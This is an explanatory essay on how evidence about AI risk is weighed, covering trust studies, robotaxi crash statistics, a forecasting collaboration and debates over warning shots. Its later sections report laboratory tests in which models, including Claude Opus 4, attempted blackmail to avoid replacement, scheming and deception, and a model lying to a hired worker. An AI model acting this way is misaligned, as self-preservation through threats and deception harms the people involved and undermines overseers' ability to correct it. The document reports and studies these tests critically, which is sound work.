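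| Whom people rated | After normal conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first study, 720 people) | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants (first study) | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general (second study, 684 people) | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general (second study) | 4.05 | 4.15 |

In the first study, the misconduct also lowered opinion of human assistants, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. In the second, the assistant was named Ezal, and people rated either all AIs or all humans. One AI's misconduct lowered opinion of AIs, but there was no detectable change in opinion of humans after one human's misconduct.

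The researchers call this a double standard, but participants still rated AIs as less likely to behave badly than humans, even after the misconduct. They changed their minds more about AIs, which can be reasonable because people know far more about humanity than about AI, so one more example should change their opinion of humans less. If someone has known 100 people, five of them dishonest, meeting another dishonest person should raise their estimate of the share of dishonest people from 5% to only about 6%. If they have known 20 AI systems, one of them dishonest, a second dishonest system should raise their estimate from 5% to almost 10%. Manoli and colleagues measured opinions only once, immediately after the story, so the effect may also fade.

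### When it is reasonable to generalize

Whether a failure should lower trust in another system depends on how likely the two are to share its cause. Let *s* be the chance that system B shares the source of system A's flaw, and *b* the chance that B has a comparable flaw for reasons of its own. Once A has proved to be flawed, the chance that B is flawed too is:

$$P(\text{B flawed}\mid\text{A flawed})=s+(1-s)\,b$$

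If *b* is 10% and both cars run the same software, *s* is 1 and B is certain to have the flaw. If the cars come from different makers that share a supplier, *s* might be 30%, which gives an estimate of 37%. If they share only the label "AI", *s* is close to zero and the estimate should stay near 10%.

By this standard, it is sounder to generalize from one Cruise taxi to the other 949 than from one bad human driver to another. People are right to think that copies of a program are alike, but in the benefits experiments they mistakenly treated programs from different builders as copies. Even that generalization could have some basis if state governments are generally poor at testing the software they buy, because the programs' failures would then have a different kind of shared cause.

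Some parts of the failure in Tempe also generalize to other companies better than others. Uber itself had decided to disable the emergency braking and to make no allowance for people crossing mid-road. Days after the crash, Waymo's chief executive said his company's cars would have handled the situation. He may well have been right, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The inattentive employee pointed to a risk for any company that relied on human supervisors, because people tend to stop watching a machine that seldom requires intervention. The participants who felt reassured when a human had the final decision might have felt less reassured after reading about Tempe.

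The flaw that led a Cruise car to drag a pedestrian was not evidence about Waymo's software. But the dispute over the video revealed that regulators depended on every company they supervised to show them what had happened in a crash.

People also make the mistake of judging machines by what humans find easy. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study that found people infer too much when an AI fails at a task humans find easy, because they assume it must be worse at everything harder. Almost any driver would recognize a woman with a bicycle, but a car that fails to do so might keep its distance on a motorway better than people do. The failure still mattered a great deal, because avoiding pedestrians is an essential part of driving.

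### What crash rates add, and what they miss

There are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, and Uber's test cars had driven about three million miles by the time of their fatal crash in March 2018. At the average human rate, the chance of at least one death over that distance was about 3.5%. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, it was about 30%. A death was therefore roughly 8.5 times as likely if the cars were that dangerous than if they matched the human rate, which justified a large increase in worry about Uber. The crash was weaker evidence about the whole industry, because several companies were testing cars and a death at any one of them was more likely.

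Waymo has driven much further. Its own analysis of 127 million driverless miles, up to September 2025, found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company has an interest in the result, which also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison, but outsiders can check much of the crash count against the reports that companies must file. For ordinary crashes, a record like this should outweigh any single alarming story.

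The same 127 million miles are too few to show whether the fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 22% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death for us to be 95% confident that it is safer than the average driver, and miles driven before a major software update are weaker evidence of how safe the fleet is afterward.

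An average may also fail to persuade individuals. Fortune (2018) reported that in a poll before the Tempe crash, 73% of American drivers considered themselves better than average. They could be right, since a minority of very dangerous drivers can pull the average down. A careful, sober driver needs to know how the machine compares with careful, sober drivers.

Rates per mile are least informative about rare failures that affect many cars at once. Cars that share software can fail together, whereas human drivers mostly make separate mistakes. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stalled in streets across the city, which nobody would have predicted from the company's injury rate.

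A fleet could have an excellent crash record and still be more dangerous than human drivers. For example, a fleet might drive a billion miles a year and kill two people in ordinary crashes, where human drivers would kill twelve. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update or a cyberattack will send thousands of cars out of control and kill 2,000 people, that adds an average of 20 deaths a year, for a total of 22. But the fleet would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without such a disaster, and during that time it would appear six times as safe as human drivers.

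## Sceptical and worried forecasters: what evidence would change their minds

A fleet's good crash record cannot rule out a rare disaster that strikes every vehicle at once. AI systems more powerful than today's have no track record at all, so people who disagree about their danger have to rely on indirect evidence. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people with opposing views and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The events they considered ranged from laboratory demonstrations to disasters that would kill 100,000 people.

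*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes its project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that could settle their dispute.

### Two groups that stayed apart

The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. They came from the institute's 2022 tournament, in which, according to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks. Each sceptic had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The eleven worried forecasters were AI safety researchers and others who had researched the subject and knew it well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended many of them.

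Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or almost no world economy, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.1% and the worried group's was 25%. The strict definition explains only part of the gap, since the medians were still 1% and 32% for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

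The groups then spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried forecaster 31. By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen to 0.12% and the worried group's had fallen to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Six worried forecasters lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of the language model GPT-4.

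Rosenberg and his co-authors doubt that the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other, since each could summarize the other's arguments well. But the summaries had at least one gap. As a reader pointed out under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics left out the worried group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, so each side thought the other was relying on a long chain of unlikely events.

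### Measuring what a question is worth

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 events that might divide the groups. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and asked for about an hour's thought on four. For each event, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

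The researchers then calculated each question's "value of information", or how much a person expects to learn from the answer. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* the event, the formula is:

$$\text{VOI}=P(C)\,D\big[P(U\mid C),\,P(U)\big]+P(\text{not }C)\,D\big[P(U\mid\text{not }C),\,P(U)\big]$$

$$D[q,p]=q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

*D* measures how far a belief has moved from *p* to *q*, and is zero if it has not moved. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of some event at 35%, then raise that 20% estimate to 28% if the event happened or lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Whether the event will happen is a good question by the study's standards, but the forecaster would learn only about 2% as much from the answer as from an oracle who revealed whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

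Even when the researchers picked the best question for each person, the median value was 5% of the oracle's for the worried group and 10% for the sceptics. The sceptics' low starting estimates limit how much they can expect to change their minds. Today's estimate should already reflect expected future ones, so someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever rising to 1%.

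### Laboratory demonstrations and disasters

The table gives the groups' median answers for some of the events. Each risk column shows the estimate if the event happens by 2030, followed by the estimate if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: sceptics | Chance of event: worried | Risk of catastrophe: sceptics | Risk of catastrophe: worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI seeking resources or self-preservation as a means to other goals | 14% | 65% | 0.15% / 0.10% | 21% / 21% |
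| A leading model shows it can deceive human experts over a sustained period | 5% | 15% | 0.22% / 0.10% | 18% / 21% |
| One AI disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage | 3% | 17% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 32% / 22% |
| Two escalating disasters (ten-minute forecast) | 0.2% | 9% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 37% / 23% |
| Two escalating disasters (one-hour forecast) | 0.25% | 5% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 17% / 23% |
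| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown (one-hour forecast) | 1% | 25% | 1.0% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |

The demonstrations in the first row are the closest thing here to a small incident, and at least half of each group said they would not change their estimate at all. Both groups thought the underlying idea, instrumental convergence, mattered. It holds that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off are useful for almost any goal an AI might have. But one forecaster from each group gave a reason to discount further examples in advance. The worried forecaster thought such behaviour was easy to demonstrate, so more examples would prove little. The sceptic thought the examples would just mean that people would not trust AI to act on its own.

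In the study, "escalating warning shots" meant two disasters in succession. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, had to kill at least 100,000 or do $10 billion of damage. A panel also had to agree that neither would have been as bad without recent advances in AI. Because damage alone was enough, forecasters may have imagined different kinds of events, such as a costly software failure or a massacre.

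After an hour's thought, the median sceptic said that two such disasters would raise their estimate of the risk to 1.3%. That is a large update, since it implies that the disasters are about 13 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. It would still leave the sceptics far below the worried group. The researchers also paired every sceptic with every worried forecaster and calculated how much each pair should expect their disagreement to change once they learned whether the two disasters had happened. For the median pair, the disagreement was expected to increase very slightly.

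### Why a disaster might reassure the worried

The worried group's answers to this question changed direction between a ten-minute exercise and an hour-long one. In the shorter exercise, the median forecaster said that escalating disasters would raise the risk to 37%. In the longer one, the median answer was 17%, lower than if no disasters occurred. Individual answers in the longer exercise ranged from 6% to 90%, and Rosenberg and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that such forecasts are fragile. But there are good reasons why a worried person might find such disasters reassuring.

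In answering the evaluators' question in the last row of the table, several worried forecasters considered that society might respond. If testers found dangerous abilities, governments might act, but the finding would also mean that danger was closer. One forecaster wrote, "I don't know how it all washes out".

The same disasters could move the two groups in opposite directions, as a made-up example shows. The risk of catastrophe is the chance that AI is dangerous, meaning it would cause a catastrophe if nobody stopped it, multiplied by the chance that society would fail to stop it. In the example, both groups agree that escalating disasters are 25 times as likely if AI is dangerous, and that these disasters would also make society more careful.

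| | AI is dangerous | Society fails to stop it | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic before | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Sceptic after | 20% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Worried forecaster before | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Worried forecaster after | 96% | 18% | 17% |

The sceptic's belief that AI is dangerous can rise twentyfold, which outweighs any improvement in safety. The worried forecaster's belief can only about double, so a good response matters more. Both have learned the same thing about AI, but the right-hand column alone doesn't show this.

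The other reason for reassurance is that many worried forecasters expected a truly dangerous AI to succeed at its first serious attempt. If AI systems fail at lesser harms first, people have time to learn. One worried forecaster argued similarly that if humanity survived a year of explosive economic growth, the AI behind it had evidently not killed everyone.

This reasoning depends on society responding to disasters. A worried forecaster who expected a strong response and then saw two disasters pass without one should become much more worried.

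### The most useful evidence is nothing happening

The question expected to reduce disagreement the most was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in realistic conditions. For the median pair, the answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

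That pair was a sceptic at 0.2% and a worried forecaster at 22.9%. If testers find the dangerous abilities, the sceptic's estimate hardly changes and the worried forecaster's rises to 30.5%, so the gap widens from 23 percentage points to 30. If testers find nothing, the worried forecaster's estimate falls to 19.4% and the gap narrows to 19 points. The expected narrowing therefore comes from the case in which testers find nothing. The same was true for the groups as a whole, because the sceptics thought testers were very unlikely to find dangerous abilities, even though such a finding would raise their median tenfold.

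No single event by 2030 could do much to change their minds, because they disagreed mostly about later years. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried). They also gave fairly similar estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried). But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A sceptic who thinks the danger is centuries away can accept that an AI system misbehaved this year and still see little reason to revise a forecast for 2100.

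### Whose change of mind would count

For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more, and the worried group's was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did so, the median worried forecaster's estimate would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered said it would make no difference to their own.

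Rosenberg and his co-authors think people treated these changes of mind as evidence, and gave them weight according to how much they trusted the person's reasoning. If someone they trusted became more worried, they would infer that the person had probably seen something important. The distrust was not quite equal, since the worried group would have given some weight to the superforecasters. Kahan and his co-authors found that people more readily accept someone as an expert if that person agrees with them. The same tendency appeared here among people who had spent weeks studying each other's arguments, although they could at least point to flaws they thought they had found.

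One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the worried side should learn from its failure to persuade, because long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that cannot persuade people with a good predictive record is probably wrong too. That is a fair reason for doubt, but that record is mostly for events a few months or years away. Rosenberg and his co-authors say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over many decades.

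The results also come from only 22 people, whom the organizers chose because they disagreed. And people may not react to events as they say they will. Worried forecasters often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because of policy news.

### What has happened since

Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030, and the answers to some will hardly matter to the dispute. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, an open problem on David Hilbert's list, or the Collatz conjecture. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not. The worried group's median was slightly lower if it happened, at 20% rather than 24%.

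In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did. These errors are weak evidence about extinction risk, because someone who correctly predicts how fast AI will improve can still be wrong about whether it will stay under control.

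Sceptical and worried forecasters may find it harder to agree on whether the evaluators' question has resolved. In May 2025 the campaigner Holly Elmore wrote that AI had already "blown past" autonomous self-replication. The question requires evaluators to find that ability and two others under realistic conditions, so a claim about self-replication alone is not enough. But a worried reader could feel that the warning has already come while a sceptic is still waiting for it.

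The institute has kept working on better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to arrange possible events in a branching diagram, so that each question depends on the answers to earlier ones. This addresses a gap in the adversarial collaboration, which never asked how people would respond to several surprises together. The collaboration has since appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), with a subtitle that refers to the "limits" of the method.

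### Can argument do what incidents cannot?

Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests a more hopeful explanation for expert disagreement, that many experts are unfamiliar with the main arguments. The experts fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that worried people seek them out. The institute's sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and barely changed their minds, which gives reason to doubt the first explanation.

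*Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists made on the Lex Fridman podcast. Like the adversarial collaboration, it concluded that the two sides differ mainly in their forecasts and their ideas about how intelligence and control work, and less in their moral values. Evidence should settle such differences more easily than differences in values, but the disputed forecasts are mostly about things nobody can observe yet.

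People who are new to the subject seem to change their minds more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports two surveys of an audience at Harvard that March, one before the event and one after. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

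Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The newcomers also became more confident after about an hour.

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The study had no comparison group, and one of its two researchers was arguing the case whose effect they measured. People also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". This assumption excludes society's response, which might be what makes a worried forecaster less worried after a disaster. The audience's 57% and the worried forecasters' 20% therefore measure different things.

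### The argument over warning shots

Many people who want stricter control of AI hope that a warning shot will persuade everyone else. In 2026, some advocates of halting work on superintelligence argued against waiting for one, because an event would have to meet many conditions to have that effect. They said it must be visceral, sudden and unexpected, and come early enough for people to act. People must also attribute it to AI and respond by turning against AI development instead of demanding more AI.

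Likely disasters tend to fail at least one of these conditions. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped someone create a pandemic, and governments might respond by using more AI to develop vaccines. A cyberattack that cut off fuel or electricity would be visceral, but people have expected such attacks for years and would probably want AI to help defend against the next one.

The forecasts support some of this list. Escalating disasters would surprise the sceptics, who gave them a chance of 1 in 400 and said they would update a great deal. But the forecasters were asked to assume that a panel had already blamed AI. After a real disaster people would argue about the cause, so even the sceptics' rise to 1.3% may overstate how much they would update. The backlash condition could also help to explain why the worried group's answers varied so much, since a disaster would be reassuring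 if it led to tighter control but not if it led to an arms race.

However, the advocates' conditions concern whether people act, which they can do without agreeing on a probability. One sceptic in the study wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity called for the same policy, because both were "too damn high". If many sceptics think this way, a warning shot could lead to political action without bringing the experts' forecasts closer together.

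Elmore (2025), founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, puts more weight on what people believe beforehand. *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know that it would confirm the danger, can recognize it quickly and know what to do next. Elmore imagines an AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients to reduce costs and suffering. In this scenario, hospitals at first blame power cuts or faulty software, and many people have lost interest by the time investigators find the cause.

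Work by Jern and his co-authors supports the general point that how people interpret an event depends on what they already believe. But a prior picture of the danger is not enough to persuade people, since the institute's sceptics could describe the worried group's picture accurately and still thought it was probably wrong. Elmore's advice seems more useful for people without a firm view, like the newcomers at Harvard.

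A comment under Elmore's essay quotes a sharper objection from the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He argues that a weak AI's failed attempt at deception will look clumsy and even funny, and that its developers will soon fix it. Anyone who promises to worry once there is a warning shot can therefore always decide that any given incident was not one. The forecasters' indifference to laboratory demonstrations fits this argument well. Their method is a partial remedy, because someone who has written down "1% if testers find these three abilities" will find it harder to move the threshold later. It works only if the question is precise and the person sticks to their answer.

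Other campaigners believe that concern can grow without a disaster. They argue that politicians can safely wait for an ordinary accident before acting, but not for one that could kill them. The events of spring 2023 give this view some support, since the three forecasters who credited the reaction to GPT-4 had seen concern spread without a catastrophe. Critics reply that most people need something visceral before they worry, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

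Campaigners most often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had seen one explode. But physicists could calculate roughly how much energy a chain reaction would release, while two careful forecasters may give a politician estimates of the danger from AI as far apart as 0.1% and 25%.

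## The Claude blackmail test of 2025: a laboratory result reported as an incident

In the 2023 forecasting study, at least half of each group said that more laboratory demonstrations of AI seeking self-preservation would not change their estimates at all. The press took much more interest in one such demonstration in May 2025, when the company Anthropic released a new AI model, Claude Opus 4, and reported that the model had often attempted blackmail in a test. Many headlines gave the impression that the engineer it threatened was a real person, but he was fictional.

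### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic described the test in Claude Opus 4's system card, a 120-page document about the model's abilities and risks. Testers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

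The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values. The threats were more frequent when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Earlier Claude models had also attempted blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic said it had designed the scenario to leave Claude only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When Claude had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers. The company called extreme actions like blackmail "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models.

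Blackmail can be rare and still occur in 84% of runs, because the test measured only the last term of this equation:

$$P(\text{blackmail})=P(\text{situation})\times P(\text{blackmail}\mid\text{situation})$$

Suppose companies use a million AI office assistants, and one in 100,000 of them faces a situation like the one in the test each year. If 84% of those ten assistants attempted blackmail, there would be about eight attempts a year. Nobody knows how often such situations really arise, so we cannot estimate from the test how much blackmail to expect.

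Anthropic concluded that its findings did not amount to "a major new risk", because the model had no consistent harmful aims, generally preferred to behave safely and was poor at pursuing any harmful aim on its own. The card also describes tests by Apollo Research, an outside organization, whose results are arguably more worrying than the blackmail. An early version of the model schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic attributed this largely, but not entirely, to the early version's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it believed it had mostly corrected before release.

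### What the headlines left out

The BBC headline *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* is wrong as a general statement, since the model tended to plead instead when it could. The article itself is accurate and covers the fictional company, the two options given to the model and Anthropic's view that such behaviour was rare. HuffPost's *Amazon-Backed AI Model Would Try To Blackmail Engineers* (2025) has the same mismatch between headline and text. Daily Caller News Foundation's headline, *New AI Model Would Rather Ruin Your Life Than Be Turned Off*, presents the reader as the target instead of the fictional engineer.

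Some coverage kept more of the context. Fortune (2025) mentioned the "fictional test" in its opening summary. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that Anthropic had put the model in a higher risk category mainly because it might help people make nuclear or biological weapons. Someone who knew only that the company had raised its risk rating and that the model had attempted blackmail could easily have assumed that the blackmail led to the higher rating.

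A year later, Siddell (2026) strayed further from the original result in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, calling the company fictional but telling the rest as real events, with a bot that "turned its ire on a user" in "a desperate bid to save itself".

Sceptical accounts could also be inaccurate. Edwards (2025), in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, wrote that the researchers told the model it had already tried ethical approaches and failed. Such an instruction would have made the result less surprising, but the system card's account of the blackmail test doesn't include one.

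Organizations that track AI failures had to decide whether a laboratory test belonged in their records. The AI Incident Database includes the HuffPost article among its incident reports. OECD's *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), an entry in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, classifies the test as a "hazard" because it caused no harm but could plausibly lead to some. That distinction is sensible, but the entry, which has an AI-written summary, also lists workers as "affected stakeholders" and psychological harm among the types of harm. A researcher who counted entries by type of harm would therefore include harm to an engineer who was invented for the test.

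### Dangerous aims or a contrived prompt

Some people read the test as an early sign that AI systems will develop dangerous aims. Peter Salib, a law professor writing for LawAI in July 2025, placed it among results "lending credence to long-standing warnings about rogue AI". He argued that as AI systems become better at pursuing goals, they will by default use any strategy that might succeed, including crimes. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar case in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He relies on instrumental convergence, saying that a sufficiently intelligent agent will work out without being told that it must survive.

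The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies in the same article that people don't behave like this. Someone fetching a cup of coffee doesn't first acquire all the world's resources so that nobody can stop them. But people have other goals and scruples that restrain them, and the comparison doesn't show whether AI systems reliably have any, which is the point in dispute.

The best evidence for reading the blackmail test as an early sign of risk came a month later, when Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let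 an executive die.

These results make it unlikely that a quirk of Anthropic's training caused the blackmail. But they are not 16 independent pieces of evidence for dangerous aims, because the companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same text. The models could all fail for the same reason, such as having learned from the same stories about AI.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, says the prompt produced the result. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said that the researchers had reworked the prompt more than 200 times until blackmail was "the only logical result", and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour outside a laboratory. Edwards argues that the model was completing a familiar plot, because its training text included decades of science fiction about machines that resist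 shutdown. He compares it to a self-propelled lawnmower that runs over someone's foot because of a real fault, not a decision to hurt anyone.

Anthropic's later research supports much of this explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned before its safety training about how an AI would act in such a story. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved more when the AI character had a different name. Further training on stories about well-behaved AI systems made it misbehave less.

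The same research found a gap in Claude's safety training. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools, such as an email account. The training therefore taught Claude much less about how to behave when acting on its own, as companies increasingly want it to do.

The Next Web (2026) argued that blackmail does the same harm whether or not the AI is playing a role. Mitchell agrees that systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing". So although the contrived prompt is a good reason to doubt that Claude wanted to survive, it doesn't show that Claude is harmless.

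The distinction matters more for catastrophic risk. A model that plays a part suggested by its prompt will probably stop when the prompt changes, whereas one with a stable aim would pursue it in many situations and have reason to hide it. Anthropic looked for such an aim in Claude Opus 4 and found no sign of one. The model also nearly always described its blackmail openly.

### The charge of advertising

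Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University whom Edwards quotes, thought the company was "getting exactly what it hoped for" from the coverage, because it made the model seem clever and a little dangerous. Quanta Magazine calls such stories "marketing copy". If that is right, people who repeat them in alarm are engaging in what the technology scholar Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that accepts an industry's boldest claims and so advertises its product.

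Quanta Magazine's main example is an earlier test of OpenAI's GPT-4. The testers told the model to hire someone and gave it an account, a false name and a credit card. Popular accounts leave this out and describe only how the model hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and lied about having a vision impairment when the worker asked if it was a robot. OpenAI's system card also left out the testers' instructions and their later interventions. Quanta had to correct its own first account of what the testers did. The criticism applies less to Anthropic, because the Claude system card disclosed the fictional setting, the instruction about goals and the lack of options. This information was available to the journalists who left it out of their headlines.

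The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic in *Claude 4 You* on the grounds that it does more of this research than its rivals and reports what it finds. A company that tests thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't test, so punishing it for the results would encourage others to stop testing.

The test was also meant to persuade. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people". In effect, the team wanted some of the persuasive effect that campaigners hope a warning shot would have, without the disaster. This aim is compatible with sincere concern, but it also gives reason to expect that Anthropic chose its most striking example.

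A company's motive can affect which results it publishes and how it presents them. It matters less when outsiders can repeat the measurement, and the researchers released the code for the June tests.

### What Anthropic has reported since

Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on thousands of examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the test. Averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI also explained its values in the training examples, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which the AI advised people on their ethical dilemmas, worked equally well, and the model trained on them also did better in a separate, broader assessment.

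Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero for blackmail, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere, because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the test, and a model trained this way would probably pass whether or not it did. Sonnet 4.5, the only other released model trained this way, almost never attempted blackmail, yet it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

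Later models' scores of zero are stronger evidence because those models had no such training. But the test has been famous since 2025, so newer models may have learned about it from their training text. Anthropic acknowledges that its methods cannot yet rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

The company has kept looking for new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which models from several developers mislabelled data, secretly altered an experiment or helped a user conceal fraud. They say these are "not real-world incidents" and call them early warning signs. They caution against ranking the models by their results, because they searched for failures and tailored some scenarios to particular models.

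### The Facebook chatbots of 2017

An earlier AI story had much less substance. In June 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's research laboratory published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper about chatbots that negotiated over how to divide books, hats and balls. The bots first learned from human negotiations, then practised against each other to get better deals. When the researchers let both bots keep learning during practice, they drifted away from normal English because they earned points for good deals, not for grammar. One produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they kept one bot fixed while the other learned.

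By the end of July, newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and some added that the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down AI. Several news organizations published corrective articles within days, but the original story kept circulating, and fact-checkers were still debunking it in 2021.

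The Claude story is harder to correct than the one about Facebook's bots. Nobody had lost control of the bots, so readers who learned the truth had no reason left for alarm. Readers who learn that the Claude test used a fictional company and limited the model's options must still decide what to make of the 84% blackmail rate.

### A test, a misreport and a real event as evidence

Newspapers would probably have run the Facebook story whether AI was dangerous or safe, so the claim that engineers had to shut the bots down has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is better evidence about journalism than about AI risk.

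How strongly a failure in testing indicates danger depends on how many scenarios the testers tried. Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 5% of possible test scenarios and a safe one in 1%. If the testers choose one scenario in advance and the model misbehaves, the likelihood ratio is 5, meaning that the dangerous model is five times as likely as the safe one to produce that result. If they try 200 scenarios and announce only that they found a failure, the ratio is about 1.15, because even the safe model would have an 87% chance of failing at least once.

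The number of attempts is therefore part of the evidence. In this example, a first failure on the tenth scenario favours danger by about 3.4 to 1, while a first failure on the 200th favours safety by more than 700 to 1. Sacks's figure, if right, could make the result much less alarming. The calculation doesn't apply directly, though, because researchers who keep revising one prompt are not making independent attempts. Readers who see only the headline will naturally assume that the testers found the behaviour at once.

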